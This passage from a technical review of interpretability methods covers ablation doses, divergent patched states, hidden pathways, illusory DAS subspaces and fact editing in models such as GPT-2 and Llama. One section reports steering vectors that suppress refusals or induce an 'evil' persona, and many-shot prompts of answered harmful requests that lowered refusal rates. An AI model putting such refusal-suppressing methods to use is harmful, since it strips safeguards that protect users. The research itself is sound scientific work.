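The neuron's own value has dose +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. For example, suppose the neuron's mean activation over a dataset is 4. In one pair of statements, its activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so for the true statement $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. In another pair, the activations are 5 and 4, so $m = 4.5$ and $\Delta = -1$.

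| Value inserted while the model reads the true statement | Dose, activations 6 and 2 | Dose, activations 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | +1 | +1 |
| Dataset mean (4) | 0 | −1 |
| The false statement's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −9 |

Mean ablation is neutral for one pair but equivalent to a complete swap for the other. Zero ablation goes further than a swap in both pairs. In the pair with activations 6 and 2, it makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or −1 at random, which may explain some of the noise in earlier studies. In the real models, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1.

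Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to several doses and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict. For each unit $r$, usually a single neuron, they swapped in its value from the partner statement, with the core there at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the right answer's margin disappeared. They fitted a straight line to this contribution:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

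The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes independently of the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Units with a negative $\gamma_r$ are counterweights, and units with a positive one are relays.

For one neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model, $\mathrm{own}_r = -0.393$ and $\gamma_r = -0.398$. In the intact model its contribution should be −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. At dose 0 the contribution becomes −0.39, and at dose −1 it is about zero. Mean or zero ablation gives a true statement and its false partner opposite doses, which cancel out on average, so the expected contribution is also −0.39 as long as it remains linear in the dose. Ablating the core would therefore raise this neuron's contribution by 0.4, but only because the signal it opposed is gone. Someone who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that the neuron was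 compensating for the ablation.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the out-of-sample $R^2$ was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that stays idle until the core's signal is lost, since such a unit would not change at small reductions. The relationship may not be exactly linear, since a quadratic curve fitted the same points with about a sixth of the squared error. The strength of the response also correlated with how closely the core's output aligned with the weights through which each unit reads the state (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), as one would expect if the coupling exists before any intervention.

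Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of the seven were backup name movers. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress the model's preferred answer. Another suppressing head had a curved response, which became almost straight when they included the strongest head in the core. On this account, the backup heads' contribution rises steadily as the name movers' signal weakens, rather than switching on when the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, however, explain the same heads through interaction effects between components.

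These results make a good case that much apparent compensation is opposition that already exists in the intact model and that the ablation releases, but they do not show that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere in the models. The main evidence comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token, while Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text. The experiments also do not rule out that some units have no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

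The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the responses level off and the line overestimates them. Common ablations often fall outside it. When Ahmad and colleagues expressed mean ablation of the two name movers as a dose, 8% of sentence pairs were out of range for one head and 40% for the other.

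## How edited states leave the range the network normally visits

Mean and zero ablation can set a unit to a value that it never takes on real inputs. Patching can also produce an unnatural state, even though every value it inserts comes from a real run, because replacing part of a state can create a combination of values that the network never reaches on any input. Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent when it falls outside the natural range. They studied how easily this happens and when it undermines a claim about the network.

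### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Suppose that a state has two units and that the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a center $c$. The states $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$ both lie on the edge of the disc, so both are natural. Patching the first unit from one into the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the center is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

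The patched state is well outside the disc, although each of its two values is an ordinary one.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching units between states in a set always gives another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its units take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state that has the first value, then patching in each remaining value from a natural state that has it. If patching never leaves the set, the resulting state must be in the set too. Some scattered sets pass this test, such as the four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes pass, so discs, ellipses and tilted boxes fail.

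The same holds for subspace patching, with the chosen directions in place of the units. In the earlier example of sentiment and formality, suppose that very positive texts are always informal. If a researcher patches the sentiment of a cheerful message into a legal contract, the resulting state combines high sentiment with high formality, which no natural state does. This happens even if the direction for sentiment is exactly right.

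Whole-state patching avoids this problem at the patched site, because the entire inserted state comes from a real run. But later attention heads also read the states at other positions, which still come from the base run, and there may be no input that produces this mixture.

The proof shows only that some pairs of natural states produce a patched state outside the natural set. The number of such pairs, and how far outside the patched states land, depend on the shape of the set. If the natural states fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random pairs give a patched state outside it. In a ball with 768 dimensions, the size of a state in GPT-2 small, swapping half of the units puts the patched state outside for nearly half of all pairs, but typically by only 1–2% of the radius.

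### How far common methods move the state

To see whether real experiments have this problem, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models. The first was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average states, as steering often does. They applied it to 100 contexts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, in an experiment on how the model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. The second method replaced 2,000 states in layer 25 of the same model with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. The third was DAS, which trains a subspace so that patching it has the predicted effect. They examined 1,000 states patched this way in a 7-billion-parameter model working on a task about prices.

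Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. Even two samples of natural states are some distance apart, so the researchers needed a baseline. For this they used natural states that the edited ones were supposed to match, such as the original state for each autoencoder reconstruction. The edited states diverged more than the baseline for all three methods. This measurement shows only that the states differ, so the researchers do not conclude that the methods are invalid or that earlier findings based on them are wrong.

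A high success rate does not show that patched states are close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues used two versions of DAS in a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. They trained the first only for the right output and the second to make the patched states resemble natural ones. The patched network gave the predicted answer in 99.7% of cases with the first version and 99.9% with the second, but the distance from natural states along the two relevant features was more than four times as large with the first (0.032 versus 0.007).

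Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report the divergence their interventions introduce. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when two fine-tuned versions of a model are merged, does so. Removing an estimated interference term from the merged model's state moved that state by 1.5–3.6% of its length at depth 3 and by 5.3–14.3% at depth 25. Even at depth 25, the change was at most 0.60 times the natural spread between prompts. These changes are modest compared with those in experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15, which Grant and colleagues cite as a reason for concern.

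The study concludes that the edited states remain within the model's natural variation, but the size of a change alone cannot establish this. Suppose natural states vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A change of 1 in the second direction is small compared with the overall spread, but it takes the state far outside the natural range. One would also have to compare each change with the natural variation in its own direction.

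### Departures that make no difference

Even a very large departure can be harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. Suppose the next layer multiplies a two-unit state by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The natural state $(3, 1)$ gives $(2, 4)$. The edited state $(103, 101)$ also gives $(2, 4)$, because the edit added 100 to both units and the two changes cancel. Any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ is in the null-space of $W$, and adding it to a state does not change the product.

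Most computations in a network are not a single matrix multiplication, so Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function $\psi$, such as everything the network does between the edited layer and its output. The behavioral null-space of $\psi$ with respect to a set of states $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}.$$

In a transformer, the choice of $\psi$ matters a great deal, because a change that lies in the null-space of the next MLP layer's first matrix still passes along the residual stream and may affect a later component. The choice of $X$ matters too, because a researcher can only check a sample of states, and a change that has no effect on any of them may have an effect on others.

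Grant and colleagues describe another harmless case, in which the edit does change something the network uses. Two features may rise and fall together within one class of inputs. Patching one of them breaks the correlation, but if the new combination is still well inside the region the network assigns to that class, the network classifies it correctly and may well do so in the usual way.

Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. In the matrix example, adding 100 to each unit leaves the output of the multiplication unchanged, so claims about that output are unaffected. But the edit changes the four products inside the multiplication by 100, −100, 200 and −200, so a claim about how much each weight contributes would be badly wrong. Similarly, an edit may alter an intermediate layer but have no effect on the final output because a later layer cancels the change.

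In a talk on their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something and claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. If an edited state produces the right answer by an unnatural route, the experiment supports only the first claim. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output.

### A class change through a silent unit

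Grant and colleagues call the harmful kind of divergence pernicious. It can activate a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under an intervention. They demonstrate this with a small circuit that they built by hand. A state $h$ with four entries feeds into three units, whose outputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75\,h_1 + 0.25\,h_2 + 0.5\,h_4 - 0.5), \\
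a_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \\
a_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. There are only four natural states, two in each class. The average of the class A states minus the average of the class B states is

$$\delta = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0) - (0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5).$$

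Mean-difference patching adds $\delta$ to each class B state, to see whether this turns it into class A.

| State | $h$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
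| B₂ + $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both class B states change to class A, so the experiment is a complete success by the usual standard. But B₁ changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Without that unit, the score would still be zero. The result is therefore not evidence of how the circuit normally detects class A.

B₂ changes class through unit 1, which also detects A₁, but the computation differs slightly from the natural one. In A₁, the first entry of the state contributes 0.75 to unit 1, enough to exceed the threshold of 0.5 by itself. In the edited B₂, the first two entries contribute $0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5$, which reaches the threshold but does not exceed it. The remaining 0.25 comes from the last entry, which keeps half of its original class B value. Unit 1 therefore activates partly because the edit did not fully remove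 class B.

Distance from the natural states would not distinguish these two cases, because each edited state is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ away from its nearest natural state, although only one of them uses the hidden unit. Liu and Chen (2026) raise the same problem more generally in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, where they note that distance at the edited site responds to both harmless and pernicious divergence.

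Grant and colleagues propose a different check. They project the edited states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. The change of class then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused it. In this example the check does not work. The convex hull is the straight line between A₁ and A₂, and the nearest point to both edited states is the midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. Its score is zero:

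$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.375 + 0.125 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + 0.5 - 1) = 0.$$

The projection therefore undoes the change for B₂ as well, where unit 3 was silent all along.

This happens because the circuit detects A₁ and A₂ with different units, and their average activates neither. Every other point on the line between them has a positive score, so the projection lands on the only point that the circuit would assign to class B. An average of natural states need not be a natural state or behave like one. Switching off unit 3 is a better check here, since it reverses the result for B₁ and leaves B₂ in class A. In a real network, though, the researcher would first have to know which unit to switch off.

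A hidden effect does not even require a silent unit. In another example by Grant and colleagues, the output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and the decision depends on whether $y$ is positive or negative. On every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so these two units cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. The base state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$ and the source state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. If a researcher patches only $h_2$, the result is $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, and $y$ becomes −1. The patch reproduces the source's output exactly, which suggests that $h_2$ carries the decision. It has only broken a balance that always holds on natural inputs. No unit has left its normal range, so looking for newly active units would not reveal the problem.

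Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in practice, because the weights that produce the two units would have to be multiples of each other, at least for the inputs that occur. Both examples show that a successful intervention can mislead in these ways, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

### An effect that depends on the context

A hidden pathway may also have consequences that no one sees during the experiment. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a final layer to the first circuit, a third class C, and a number $c$ that stands for the context. With $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ as before, the scores for the classes are

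$$y_A = a_1 + a_2 + 0.5\,a_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = a_3 + c - 1.$$

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. On natural states $a_3$ is zero, so only the context can raise the score for C. For the edited B₁, $a_3$ is 0.5, which raises the score for C even without any contribution from the context.

| State | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | A | A | C |
| A₂ | A | A | A |
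| B₁ or B₂ | B | B | C |
| B₁ + $\delta$ | A | C | C |
| B₂ + $\delta$ | A | A | C |

An experiment run only at $c = 0.5$ would show that adding $\delta$ changes class B to class A, as intended. At $c = 1$, however, the edited B₁ is classified as C, although none of the natural states are. The edited B₁ switches to C once $c$ exceeds 0.75, while the natural states switch only above 1.25, or above 1.5 for A₂. The edited B₂, which does not activate the hidden unit, behaves like A₁ in every context.

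An edit that seems to do nothing can have the same kind of effect. If someone raises $a_3$ to 0.5 while the circuit processes A₂, the prediction remains A in any context up to $c = 1.25$. Between 1.25 and 1.5, the edited circuit predicts C, while the unedited circuit still predicts A. If all the tested contexts have $c$ below 1.25, the edit will appear to be in the behavioral null-space.

In a language model, the context would be the rest of the prompt or the text the model writes next. A patch that works on all 15 templates of the indirect object task might have an unexpected effect in a sentence unlike any of them. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to test their interventions in varied contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test them all. Finding no unexpected change in a new context is therefore only mildly reassuring, though finding one is good evidence of a problem.

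### Whether any prompt could produce a steered state

Grant and colleagues compared edited states with samples of natural ones. A stricter test is whether any text could have produced a given edited state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no text could have produced a given steered state.

Take a steered state $\tilde r_i$ at position $i$ of one prompt and the natural state $r'_k$ at position $k$ of another. Their squared distance depends on the model's parameters $\Theta$ and the steering vector $v$:

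$$g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r'_k - \tilde r_i \rVert^2.$$

The two states coincide only where $g$ is zero. If the MLP layers use a smooth nonlinear function such as GELU, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so one choice of parameters and vector for which $g$ is not zero rules out the first case. Such a choice exists with $v = 0$, because Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues showed earlier that two different prompts almost surely lead to different states. If $\Theta$ and $v$ are drawn at random from ordinary continuous distributions, the probability of a match is therefore zero. There are only countably many prompts and positions, so the probability of a match with any of them is also zero.

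Trained models and real steering vectors are not drawn at random. To cover trained models, Mishra and colleagues rely on another result from the earlier work, that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves the property. To cover real steering vectors, they prove a separate theorem about differences between average states, which are functions of the model's parameters. The theorem assumes that the example prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and that no position has the same token in all the prompts of a set. Prompts for chat models often violate the second condition because they open with the same formatting tokens, though a weaker condition would probably be enough.

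A third theorem shows that if a steering vector is chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one position, the two runs almost surely differ at the next position. The theorems do not cover quantized models, which store numbers at low precision, but Mishra and colleagues got similar experimental results with a 4-bit model.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how far a steered state is from the nearest natural one or whether the later layers process it differently. The theorem for random vectors applies even to a vector a billionth as long as those used in practice. Adding that vector would almost surely take the state off the set that prompts can reach exactly, but the output would hardly change. The state would still be very close to that set, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction of two whole numbers, yet there are fractions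 as close to it as one likes.

A state can also be reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it, and still lie outside the range the network normally visits. For example, a prompt of random characters produces a reachable state even if the model never processed anything like it in training. Exact reachability is therefore too loose a standard in this respect, though it is too strict in another.

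Mishra and colleagues also ran experiments, which are more informative about how far steered states are from natural ones. They steered three chat models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They then tried to recover a prompt from the steered states. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order, tries every token in the vocabulary at each one, and keeps the token whose state matches. It recovered the original prompts from natural states, but on steered states it failed at the first token in every case. When they made it accept the token with the nearest state, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, even with strong steering, and that prompt produced an ordinary, unsteered answer.

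This is some evidence that steering moves a state away from its own prompt without moving it towards another. But the search only covers prompts of the same length and fixes one token at a time, so it could easily miss a longer or differently worded prompt that produces a state closer to the steered one.

Mishra and colleagues also tested longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test question. With 32 or more examples, the model they report on in detail refused less often, as it did under steering, but its states grew more distant from the steered ones as the number of examples increased. They infer that the two methods work differently inside the model. That may be right, but a long series of examples changes a state in many ways unrelated to refusal, and an overall distance includes all of those changes. The part of the state that controls refusal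 could be similar in both cases even if the rest differs.

Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can make a model do. The warning is sound, since steering a model does not show that any prompt would have the same effect. The theorem does not rule out such a prompt, however, because many different internal states can lead to the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones for future work.

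Comparing outputs is more useful than testing exact reachability for judging whether a departure matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes such a comparison on questions like "What is four days after Monday?". Steering in a straight line between two states produced outputs far from those the model gives naturally, while steering along a curved surface fitted to its natural states produced outputs close to them. A reachability test could not have revealed this difference, because steered states of either kind almost surely fail it.

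## The dispute over illusory subspaces

Grant and colleagues built their hidden pathways by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report using DAS to find one in a trained language model. They argue that a researcher could easily mistake it for the model's own representation of a feature, and they call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that it is an ordinary fact about distributed representations, not an illusion.

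### How two useless directions make a useful one

Patching along a direction can have the intended effect only if the base and source states differ along that direction and the later layers respond to changes along it. A direction that carries a feature meets both conditions. But a researcher or a training procedure can also construct a direction that meets both by combining one that meets only the first with one that meets only the second.

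Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For the input $x$, the state and the output are

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 would affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is a hidden pathway. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. The illusory direction points equally along the first two units:

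$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1,\ 1,\ 0).$$

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, which differ by $4/\sqrt 2$ along $v$. The patch adds $4/\sqrt 2$ times $v$, or $(2, 2, 0)$, to the base state. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, in which unit 3 still has its base value. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

| What is patched | State after the patch | Output |
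|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching units 1 and 2 together doesn't change the output, even though $v$ involves only those two units, because unit 2 stays at zero when both take their source values. Patching along $v$ turns half of the difference in unit 1 into a change in unit 2, which affects the output.

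If $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to unit 1, the patch changes unit 2 by $(x' - x)\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, where $x'$ is the source input. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where $v$ is an equal mixture of the two units. A method that rewards large effects will therefore tend to find such a mixture if both kinds of unit are present.

### A direction in an MLP that the task does not need

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The heads that steer the name movers in this task are in layers 7 and 8, and signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 is between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

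Makelov and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS subspace on the 3,072 hidden units of this MLP, at the last token. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause, so a successful patch should make the model assign the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. They measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. At 100% the logits are equal, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that had not appeared in training.

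Patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%, slightly strengthening the model's prediction of the right name.

They propose two tests to find out whether such a direction is illusory. Both rely on the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which turns the MLP's 3,072 hidden units into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state must therefore be in the null-space of $W_{\text{out}}$, where changes have no effect on the output. One can split any direction into a part in this null-space and a part that the matrix reads:

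$$v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{read}}.$$

The first test patches along $v_{\text{read}}$ alone. If the effect remains, the patch did not depend on variation that the model ignores. The second test compares how widely the natural states spread along $v_{\text{read}}$ and $v_{\text{null}}$. In an illusion, states for the two name orders differ mainly along $v_{\text{null}}$ and hardly at all along $v_{\text{read}}$.

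The MLP direction failed both tests. Its two parts were about equally long (0.65 and 0.75), as expected from the argument about mixtures, and the natural states differed much more along the null part. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained another direction on the residual stream after layer 8. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so they defined the part that is read as the 192 dimensions from which the three name movers compute their attention.

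| What is patched | Reduction, layer 8 MLP | Reduction, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the rest | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

They accept the residual-stream direction as genuine because it passes the tests and because there is independent evidence of what reads from it and what writes to it. The direction closely matches the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. The heads that signal the name order were also the only components whose output along this direction depended on that order.

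The genuine direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, so such an excess is not a sign of this illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes the excess largely to the training objective.

Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP carries the signal in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, so that patching the whole MLP conceals them. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they made an MLP with random weights and outputs about as large as the real one's, trained a DAS direction on its hidden units, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's position between the two groups of heads and from the training of the direction.

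The result extends beyond single directions. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Splitting each of its directions into a null part and a read part, then patching all 200 parts together, lowered the reduction to 17%, even though the resulting subspace contains the original one. This matches the three-unit network, where patching units 1 and 2 together has no effect. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect about as strong as before (190% and 200%).

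Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream, because earlier components cannot send information around it at the same token position. This probably lowers the risk of finding an illusory subspace but does not remove it, because the hidden layer of their three-unit network is also a bottleneck for all information and still contains an illusory direction.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

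The same mathematics may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to early and middle MLP layers, then developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing $W_{\text{out}}$ in one such layer. The edits succeeded, which seemed to support the localization.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly, and traced how much each MLP layer helped to restore the right answer after they added noise. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, the default for this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most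 other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages make the result look slightly more dramatic than it is. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so edit success varied little within a layer and left tracing little to explain. The more important finding is that edits work at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

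Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing problem that were closer to causal tracing. In the closest, the edit had to make the model give the true answer even when noise corrupted the subject. Tracing results helped predict success in this version, but explained only about 3% more of the variance. They conclude that where a run carries the information is a different question from where a change can best alter the answer. This leaves open whether the tracing results are correct. They studied short English prompts about simple facts in two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

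Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. ROME replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}} + ab^\top$, a rank-one edit, which adds $(b \cdot u)\,a$ to the MLP's output for a hidden state $u$. Patching from $u_{\text{src}}$ into $u_{\text{base}}$ along $v$ adds

$$\big(v \cdot (u_{\text{src}} - u_{\text{base}})\big)\, W_{\text{out}}\, v.$$

If $a$ is this vector and $b$ is any vector with $b \cdot u_{\text{base}} = 1$, the edit changes the MLP's output at that token exactly as the patch does. The edit is permanent and also affects other tokens, but this made little difference to the answers in the paper's experiments. So if an MLP has an illusory direction, there is also an edit to that layer that works, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

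They also tested the converse, starting from actual ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, they could approximate these edits well by setting the component along a single direction to zero, rather than copying it from another run. When they removed the null part of the direction, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The edits thus appear to use differences between subjects that $W_{\text{out}}$ normally ignores. This is not a flaw in the edits, since they are meant to change the model, but their success does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

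Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond facts and MLPs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, focusing on the 16 that probes had identified as best at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a standard method made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads usually had little effect, so there seemed to be good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

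But the standard method computes its steering vectors from the same states that the probes use, which favors the heads that the probes select. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets were often as effective as the selected one, and both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the full model. They then tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five were just as effective, though none of the five had high probing accuracy. An optimized edit can therefore succeed at many places, so its success is weak evidence about which of them the model uses on its own. The experiment leaves open whether these edits used directions that the model normally ignores.

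### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) do not dispute that patching can have these effects. They mainly object that explanations everyone accepts would also fail the tests.

Their example is unit 3 of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the input. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a part that the output ignores:

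$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) = \underbrace{(0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)}_{\text{read}}.$$

Patching unit 3 gives an output of 5 when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the read part gives 1.8. Four fifths of the effect disappears, so unit 3 would count as illusory under the first test.

This calculation is wrong because the patching formula requires a direction of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. Along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt 5$ the two states differ by $4/\sqrt 5$, so the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ to the base state $(1, 0, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so unit 3 passes the test.

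Their conclusion still holds, because the illusory direction also passes the first test. The network has only one output, which reads only one direction, so the read part of $v$ points the same way as that of unit 3, and patching it also gives 5. The second test is no better here, because it makes the genuine direction, unit 3, look more suspicious than the illusory one. Natural states vary twice as much along the ignored part of unit 3 as along its read part, while for $v$ the ratio is only 1.2.

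The first test does work if one treats units 1 and 2 as an MLP and unit 3 as the residual stream that bypasses it. Within this MLP, the read part of $v$ is unit 2 alone, and patching unit 2 has no effect. This resembles GPT-2 small, where the name-order signal also bypasses the MLP. But the test then depends on deciding beforehand which units belong together.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that one can describe the three-unit network with other axes, so that $v$ carries the input to the output and unit 3 is a mixture of one axis that the output ignores and another that never varies. Wu and colleagues make a similar point by writing the network's computation as

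$$x - x + x = x,$$

where the first two terms are the contributions of $v$ and of the direction at right angles to it in the plane of units 1 and 2. On this description, $v$ holds a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Nothing in the network's behavior favors one description over the other. Makelov and colleagues prefer theirs for real models because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work, which makes them reasonable units of explanation.

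Wu and colleagues also give a more general reason not to be suspicious of ignored directions. Training does not require a network's natural states to vary only at right angles to the null-space of the next matrix. If a feature is spread over many units, its natural variation will usually have a component that the next matrix ignores. They are right, so finding a null component in a learned direction proves nothing. Even a moderate loss of effect after removing that component is weak evidence, since DAS may use ignored variation to strengthen a patch in an MLP that really does carry the feature. For the direction in GPT-2 small, the −8% from patching the whole MLP and the success with random weights are therefore more informative than the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

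### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction would have misled anyone. DAS studies usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which here is the share of cases in which the patch makes the model predict the wrong name. It was only 4.2% for this direction, compared with about 85% in Wu and colleagues' earlier study of another model, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The percentage reduction in the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%, but the model's behavior has barely changed.

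That example is far from the actual case. The logit difference averaged about 3.3 in these sentences, and reducing it by 46.7% leaves about 1.8. If the two names were the only candidates, the probability of the correct one would fall from about 96% to 85%. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the signal, so changing one component will rarely reverse the answer.

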